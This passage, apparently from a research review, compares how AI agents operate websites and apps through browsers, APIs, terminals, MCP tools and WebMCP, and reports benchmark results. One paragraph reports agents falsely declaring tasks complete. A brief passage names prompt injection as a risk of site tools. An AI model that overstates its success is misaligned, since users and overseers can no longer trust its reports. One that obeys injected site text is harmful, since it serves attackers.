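A web page also exists as text, so researchers can compare interfaces without involving pixels. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-4o agents on WebArena, a test that uses working copies of several kinds of website. One agent clicked and typed in a browser, another called the sites' APIs from Python code, and a hybrid agent could do both. The browsing agent received the accessibility tree instead of screenshots, so none of its failures came from misreading a picture.

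| Website | API commands available | Browsing | API | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Online shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit-style forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| All tasks, including some across sites | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

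One task was to count a particular user's commits, or saved changes, to a project on GitLab. The browsing agent found the list of commits, but other people's commits filled the top of a very long page. It used up its 15 steps scrolling before it reached the user's commits, and answered zero. The API agent requested the commits and counted the matching ones in three lines of code.

APIs also have gaps. Song and colleagues examined 100 tasks and found that 50 could not be solved with the available commands alone. The forum had 18 commands, none for voting on posts. The researchers wrote 13 more, and the API agent's score rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. On the forum, the hybrid agent scored far more than the other two combined, probably because many tasks need both methods. When asked to delete a product's negative reviews on the shop administration site, for instance, it found the product's address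 through the API, then opened the page to delete the reviews because no command could do so.

APIs also helped newer models. When *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the hybrid experiment with five of them, API access raised every model's WebArena score by 12 to 20 points. GPT-5's score rose from 36.5% to 49.9%. Tools that a language model had written by recording sequences of clicks as reusable functions were much less reliable, and mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. With tools written by the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5's score fell from 52.9% to 50.9%.

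*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared browsing shopping websites with three more direct routes: an MCP server for each shop, a search index of all the shops' pages, and NLWeb, which lets a site answer questions in ordinary language. The browsing agents again worked from the accessibility tree. They averaged an F1 score of 0.67 and took about 290 seconds per task, while agents using the other routes averaged 0.75 to 0.77 and took 50 to 62 seconds. Some of the gain may come from better search, because the other routes used a search engine that matches by meaning, while the browsing agents had only each shop's ordinary text search. The advantage also largely disappeared for vague requests, such as finding a substitute for a product, where browsing scored 0.63 and MCP scored 0.59.

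### Better models close the gap in accuracy

Song and colleagues found an advantage for APIs in large part because browsing agents were weak in 2024. Zhu and Cai report that the best agent in the original WebArena study scored 14.4%, compared with 78.2% for people. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent later scored 58.1% on the same test using only the screen, a mouse and a keyboard, well above GPT-4o's 38.9% with browsing and APIs combined. On WebArena, then, a better model specialized in computer use raised scores more than adding an API did.

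*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest comparison using recent models, with 729 tasks on three workplace platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab, and ERPNext for business administration. One agent used a browser, with access to screenshots, the accessibility tree and JavaScript. Another called ready-made tools from publicly available MCP servers. A third worked in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and wrote its own API requests. The table shows success rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

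| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

For three of the four models, the browser and the terminal were about equally accurate, but the browser cost two to six times as much. On the GitLab tasks, most of which come from WebArena, the browser agents passed 81% to 85% and beat the terminal agents with every model. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had passed 12.8% of WebArena's GitLab tasks by browsing and 43.9% through the API. Bechard and colleagues adapted the tasks and the grading, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rise in browser scores is far too large to be explained by those adaptations.

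Sonnet 4.6 also did much better here than the 26.6% it scored from screenshots in ASIL's test. The tasks here were simpler, and the agent could both see each page and read its text. A low score for "screenshot and click" therefore doesn't apply to browser agents that can also read the page's text.

The MCP tools did worst even though they are a structured interface. ServiceNow's server had 83 tools but none for ordering from a catalog, reading a dashboard chart or several other jobs, which ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Even on tasks for which tools existed, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24% with them and 76% from the terminal, because some tools let it fill in only a few of a record's many fields. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the tools with a single one that could send any request to the platform's API, Sonnet 4.6's overall score rose to 73.5%, at 15 cents per task. This matched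 the browser and the terminal, so the earlier low scores came from the limited tools rather than from MCP itself.

This seems to conflict with the ASIL result, where the more restricted interface did better than UNO. The likely reason is that Xie and Chen wrote ASIL's actions for the programs and kinds of task in their test, while the MCP servers were general and often lacked the necessary operation. Models' training also covers ordinary web APIs well but may cover UNO less thoroughly.

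### Screenshots against the text of a page

An agent can receive a web page as a picture or as text, and the kind of text matters too. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested models on 330 ServiceNow tasks with three versions of each page: the accessibility tree, the tree plus a screenshot, and the full HTML (the code that defines the page).

| Model | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | Full HTML |
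|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4% | no image input | 27.6% |

The HTML helped the stronger models much more than a screenshot did. It included layout details, such as which element lies on top of another, and with it the stronger models made fewer clicks that a covering element blocked. But the HTML was about eight times as long as the tree, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b often tried to click elements that did not exist when given it.

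Forty of these tasks involved reading a dashboard chart. GPT-5.1 solved about ten more of them when given the HTML than when given the accessibility tree. It received no picture in either case, so the HTML probably contained values or labels that the tree left out. An agent described as having "the text of the page" may lack the numbers in a chart, depending on which text it gets.

Accessibility trees can also omit state that is obvious on screen. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) reports that a locally run model succeeded much more often with the tree than with screenshots alone, which often led it to click in the wrong place. But the tree did not distinguish the elements of a pop-up dialog from those of the page behind it, so an agent reading the tree may keep trying to use a button that the dialog has blocked.

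This may be one reason why screenshots still help agents that already have text. When Lou and colleagues removed screenshots from two kinds of browsing agent running GPT-5, success fell by 5 to 10 points without extra tools and by 2 to 7 points with them. But Steiner and colleagues left them out because screenshots had lowered scores in earlier shopping experiments. New tests still often rely on screenshots alone. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test across desktop, mobile and web software, uses them for its main results because they are available everywhere.

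Agents often declare success when they have failed. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and software on 152 tasks across six imitation Russian websites, such as a bookstore and a hotel search. Some agents could read the page's elements, and others saw only screenshots. One combination declared every task finished but had met the conditions on only 59% of them. The benchmark could detect this because its event log records what the website registered, such as the date it received, rather than how the page looked.

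### State that the API leaves out

Hidden state can also put an agent that uses an API at a disadvantage. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and Bechard and colleagues included ten tasks that require this. The browser agent needed two clicks to switch users. The terminal agent found what looked like the right API command and received a reply indicating success, but nothing had changed. The setting was stored in cookies, small pieces of data that a site keeps in the browser. The terminal agent never found out that it had to copy them, and it failed all ten tasks.

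The terminal agent couldn't see the numbers displayed on dashboard charts, so it queried the underlying tables and recalculated the values. This usually worked, but the results could differ from the displayed numbers when a chart rounded values or applied a rule of its own. The browser agent could read the displayed numbers directly, but it was no more accurate on the 40 chart tasks, which were among the hardest for both agents.

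With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the browser agent solved 51 tasks that the terminal agent failed, and the terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed. Choosing the right agent for every task would have given 89.1%, about 15 points more than either agent alone. Some of that gain is luck, since an agent that retried its failed tasks would also solve some of them. When Bechard and colleagues gave one agent both interfaces, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%, no better than with one interface. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, despite instructions to prefer the terminal for data, and sometimes took 30 to 50 actions to set a filter that a few API requests could have replaced. The stronger Opus 4.6 reached 83.0% with both interfaces, four points above its score with the terminal alone.

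## How often a structured interface exists, and what it costs to build

Most of the tests in which data or an API beat the screen used cases where the data or API was available. Zhang and colleagues selected papers that came with source tables, and Stähle and colleagues built the five applications that their VACP agents operated. In practice, an agent's gain also depends on how often such data or APIs exist and how much effort it takes to add them.

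### Published figures with usable data

Zhang and colleagues found a machine-readable table in only 10,540 (28%) of 37,635 biology preprints with supplements, even though biologists deposit the data behind their figures more often than most scientists. Claude Code could link at least one figure to a table in 8,197 of those 10,540 papers. The team then took one linked figure from each of 7,487 papers. Claude Code could rebuild 3,894 (17%) of the 22,541 panels in these figures, and the rebuilt panels came from 1,568 figures.

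Multiplying the rates for each stage gives a rough estimate. If the agent tries one linked figure per paper, a random preprint with supplements has about a 4.6% chance of yielding a linked figure with at least one panel that the pipeline could rebuild. Including preprints without supplements would lower that chance. It should be much higher for journals that publish source data for each figure, such as those in the Nature Portfolio.

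An agent looking for a single number would succeed more often than this, because some of the pipeline's rules only make sense for a test. The pipeline rejected panels with exact values printed on them, which are the easiest for an agent to read, and panels whose marks had no visible name to use in a question. It kept only quantitative charts, so photographs and diagrams presumably account for part of the other 83%.

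The remaining rules excluded panels that would be difficult for any agent, such as those that depend on a specialized analysis. The table also had to be complete, so if a bar showed activity relative to a control group, the files had to identify the control.

The agent was not allowed to guess between columns either. A table of genes often has one column of raw p-values, which measure statistical evidence, and another of p-values adjusted for testing thousands of genes at once. A volcano plot shows the negative logarithm of one of these. A raw value of 0.000001 would put a gene's dot at a height of 6, and an adjusted value of 0.0001 would put it at 4. If the paper doesn't name the column, an agent with only the table can't tell which of the two exact values was plotted. Looking at the figure would resolve this, because even an agent that reads charts imprecisely can distinguish a height of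 4 from 6.

### Live charts, old pictures and closed programs

Charts in live web pages are much better candidates for a structured interface, because the browser needs the data or the specification to draw them. To connect a Vega-Lite chart to VACP, a developer passes it the chart's place on the page, the running chart and the specification, all of which the page already has. But Stähle and colleagues point out that an agent can't reach the specification until someone makes it available while the page runs. Most web charts that have exact data don't make it available to agents.

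Scans and charts saved as ordinary images in PDFs have no such data. Some PDFs store charts as shapes with exact coordinates, which gives a program the same partial help as an SVG file. A developer can add an interface to an old figure only if the original data survive.

Xie and Chen reached six of their fifteen desktop programs through files, four through built-in scripting and five through a service or API. Their method requires at least one open way to read a program's state and one to carry out meaningful operations. It does not cover programs that combine closed code, files that are hard to unpack and no good scripting or service interface.

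Xie and Chen argue that coverage looks better when counted by function, because for most common functions at least one program qualifies. That helps a user who is free to switch programs, but not a company whose records are in a closed one. We also can't tell from their fifteen programs how common open access is, since Xie and Chen chose programs that had it.

### How much code an interface takes

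Stähle and colleagues counted the lines of code needed to add VACP to their applications. Vega-Lite and Mosaic vgplot are declarative languages, in which a developer describes a chart and the software draws it. The car chart was custom-built with React and D3.

| Application | Built with | Total lines | Lines describing meaning | Lines defining actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health, Seattle weather, US flights | Vega-Lite | 37 | 0 | 0 |
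| Olympic athletes | Mosaic vgplot | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Car specifications | React and D3 | 395 | 47 | 224 |

For the declarative charts, an adapter reads the data fields, encodings and selections from the specification, so the developer writes no actions by hand. A custom chart has no standard description, so its developer has to give each interactive part a fixed identifier, turn the chart's functions into named actions, and add code that keeps the reported state consistent with what is on screen.

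These counts are probably near the low end. VACP's designers added it to the applications themselves, and the totals leave out the adapters that someone has to write for each charting language. The library works only on the web. Line counts are also a poor measure of the time needed to test an interface or maintain it when the chart changes.

Agents did very well on the declarative applications even though no one had written descriptions of what the data meant. But the datasets in those applications have easily understood fields, such as country, year and temperature. A specification that plots a company database column called "amt_2" would help an agent less. A person would have to explain what the column means, because an adapter can only copy its name.

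An interface simpler than VACP may provide most of the benefit. In a later part of the experiment, Stähle and colleagues gave agents a fixed set of MCP tools written for each application. The agents could use these tools to access the application's state, actions and data, but had no screenshots or DOM. They succeeded in 89% of runs, 8 percentage points below agents with VACP, and used the fewest tokens of any group. Agents with screenshots and the DOM had succeeded in 28% to 73% of runs, depending on the model. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had replaced Gemini 3 Pro by then, but it suggests that most of the improvement comes from ordinary tools with data access and a small part from VACP's richer description.

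In another added condition, agents had screenshots, the DOM and all of VACP except its data queries. They did better than agents without VACP's actions, so the controls helped even without exact data. But they were weaker on tasks that required identifying something, because they failed to read exact values. Restoring the queries raised success and reduced both token use and time.

### What automation leaves to people

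Coding models can now do some of this work. Xie and Chen gave GPT-5.4 a human-reviewed, 97-line description of the API of Gitea, the code-hosting site. In one 24.8-second call, the model turned this into one view of the site's state and two actions. An automatic audit found no errors, and the result passed all six trial runs, three on the host computer and three in an isolated container.

The 24.8 seconds cover only the part that was easiest to automate. People still had to review the work of finding a usable interface, designing tasks and checks, writing any program-specific code, and keeping the visible window in sync with changes made in the background. Xie and Chen don't report how many hours this took. Gitea is also a favorable case because its web API already has named operations with defined inputs.

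Two actions are also very few. In the workplace test by Bechard and colleagues, even a much larger set of ready-made tools lacked the operations that most of the ServiceNow tasks required. Generating an adapter quickly is useful, but someone has to decide which operations users will need, and an omission may not show up until an agent fails.

### WebMCP in late 2026

Without a common format, agents would have to learn each site's interface. MCP already provides one for tools, and some analysis software uses it, including Embedding Atlas, a tool for exploring large datasets visually. But an MCP server normally runs apart from the web page. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* notes that developers must therefore reproduce the user's login and current state on the server. Otherwise, the server could look up Northgate's composting share but would have no record of the year the user had just selected.

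WebMCP puts the tools in the page instead. The page registers each tool with a name, a description, a list of permitted inputs and a function to run. An agent gets the current list of tools from the browser and requests a call to one of them. The browser runs the function inside the page, with the user's login and settings, and the agent receives the result. The composting chart could offer a tool called "get_share" that takes a district, a year and a type of housing. An agent could use it to get the figure for apartments in Northgate in 2019 without touching the slider.

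Google's developer documentation, last updated in October, describes WebMCP as a proposed standard that may still change (Google, 2026). The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, has editors from Microsoft and Google. The W3C, a web standards body, hosts the group, but the draft is not on the W3C's formal track to becoming a standard. The unofficial guide listed the following support on November 5, 2026.

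| Browser or agent | Support for WebMCP |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Trial, from version 149 |
| Edge | Trial, from version 150 |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Supported |
| Brave | Experimental |
| Firefox, Safari | Position under discussion |

The trials are origin trials, in which registered sites can use an unfinished browser feature for a limited time. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, planned a trial through version 156 and estimated a full release in version 157 (*Intent to Experiment*, 2026). Google's *Chrome 157 Release Notes* gave November 3 as that version's release date. Two days later, the guide still listed Chrome's support as a trial, so the full release may have been delayed, or the list may have been out of date. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page gave November 17 as the end date of Edge's trial.

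Companies are adopting WebMCP before the standard is finished. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products. In May, Google had promised support "soon" in Gemini in Chrome, its browser assistant. Early adopters have extra work, however, because the draft has changed. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several changes that would break existing code, including the removal of two functions in March and a later move of the whole interface to a different part of the browser. It is unclear how many sites offer WebMCP tools.

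### Tools for a chart's values

A site can support WebMCP without giving agents the values in its charts. The draft defines how a page offers tools, and each site decides which ones to offer. A shop might offer a tool for adding items to a cart but none for its price-history chart, which agents would still have to read from pixels. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists exploring a dashboard as one use, but ChatGPT can do this only if the dashboard's developer has written suitable tools.

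The easiest way to add tools, which Google is testing, only requires developers to label existing web forms. Chromium's developers say this involves no restructuring of the site, but a chart isn't a form, so returning its values would normally take a JavaScript function. They hope most such functions will be thin wrappers around existing code, but acknowledge that sites may have to duplicate some of what their interfaces already do. Google warns that highly complex sites will probably need restructuring or extra code to handle their state. Dashboards with linked charts and filters are likely to be among these sites.

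Publishers often embed a dashboard from one site in a page on another. Chrome blocks the embedded dashboard's tools unless the surrounding page allows them, and OpenAI does not yet support tools that only embedded content provides. An agent may therefore be able to use a dashboard's tools on its original site but see only pixels when the same dashboard appears in a news article. Agents also have to visit a page to find out whether it has any tools.

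Access to data brings security risks that a screenshot mostly avoids. OpenAI warns that tools may expose functions that the visible page does not have, with a risk of leaking data or of prompt injection, in which text from a site tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. If a developer gave "get_share" an option to return the records behind each bar, it might reveal what individual households had said in a district with only forty replies, so developers have to decide what data to withhold.

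### Exact numbers and wrong answers

PlotGround's agent made a few errors even when it had the source tables. Its correct answers were almost exact, so the errors probably came from choosing the wrong row or column, or from a wrong calculation.

Building the benchmark raised similar problems. Claude Code had recorded a recipe for computing each reference answer. During the human review, Zhang and colleagues corrected some recipes and discarded questions whose recipes they couldn't verify. Strict rules had already removed most ambiguous cases by then, so an agent working with ordinary files will probably have more trouble.

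Using the wrong definition can cause a larger error than misreading a bar. Suppose the town sent its composting survey to 200 households in Northgate, 40 replied, and 25 of those said they compost. That is 62.5% of the replies but only 12.5% of the households surveyed. The chart's 62.37% would be a third figure, perhaps weighted to match the district's mix of housing. A data file might contain all three. An agent that reported 12.5% would give an exact value for the wrong quantity, and would be further from the chart's figure than an agent that read the bar a few pixels too high.

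Stähle and colleagues found that most of the failures that remained with VACP came from misinterpreting data or requesting the wrong data, as when GPT-5.2 interpreted "outlier" narrowly. A written definition attached to the field or the task could prevent some of these errors. Someone who knows what the numbers mean has to write that definition, and the specification may not contain it.

Exact values can also mislead when a person and an agent share a dashboard. If the person changes the housing filter after the agent looks up Northgate but before it looks up Southgate, the comparison will be wrong even though both values are exact. VACP marks every snapshot of an application's state with a time and an identifier, so an agent can detect the change by comparing snapshots.

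Missing records are harder to notice than missing tools. An agent with no command for ordering a laptop will usually find out when it tries to order one. But if a query returns only the filtered rows, or a deposited table omits one group of animals, the agent can still calculate an average to six decimal places, and nothing in the result will show that records are missing.
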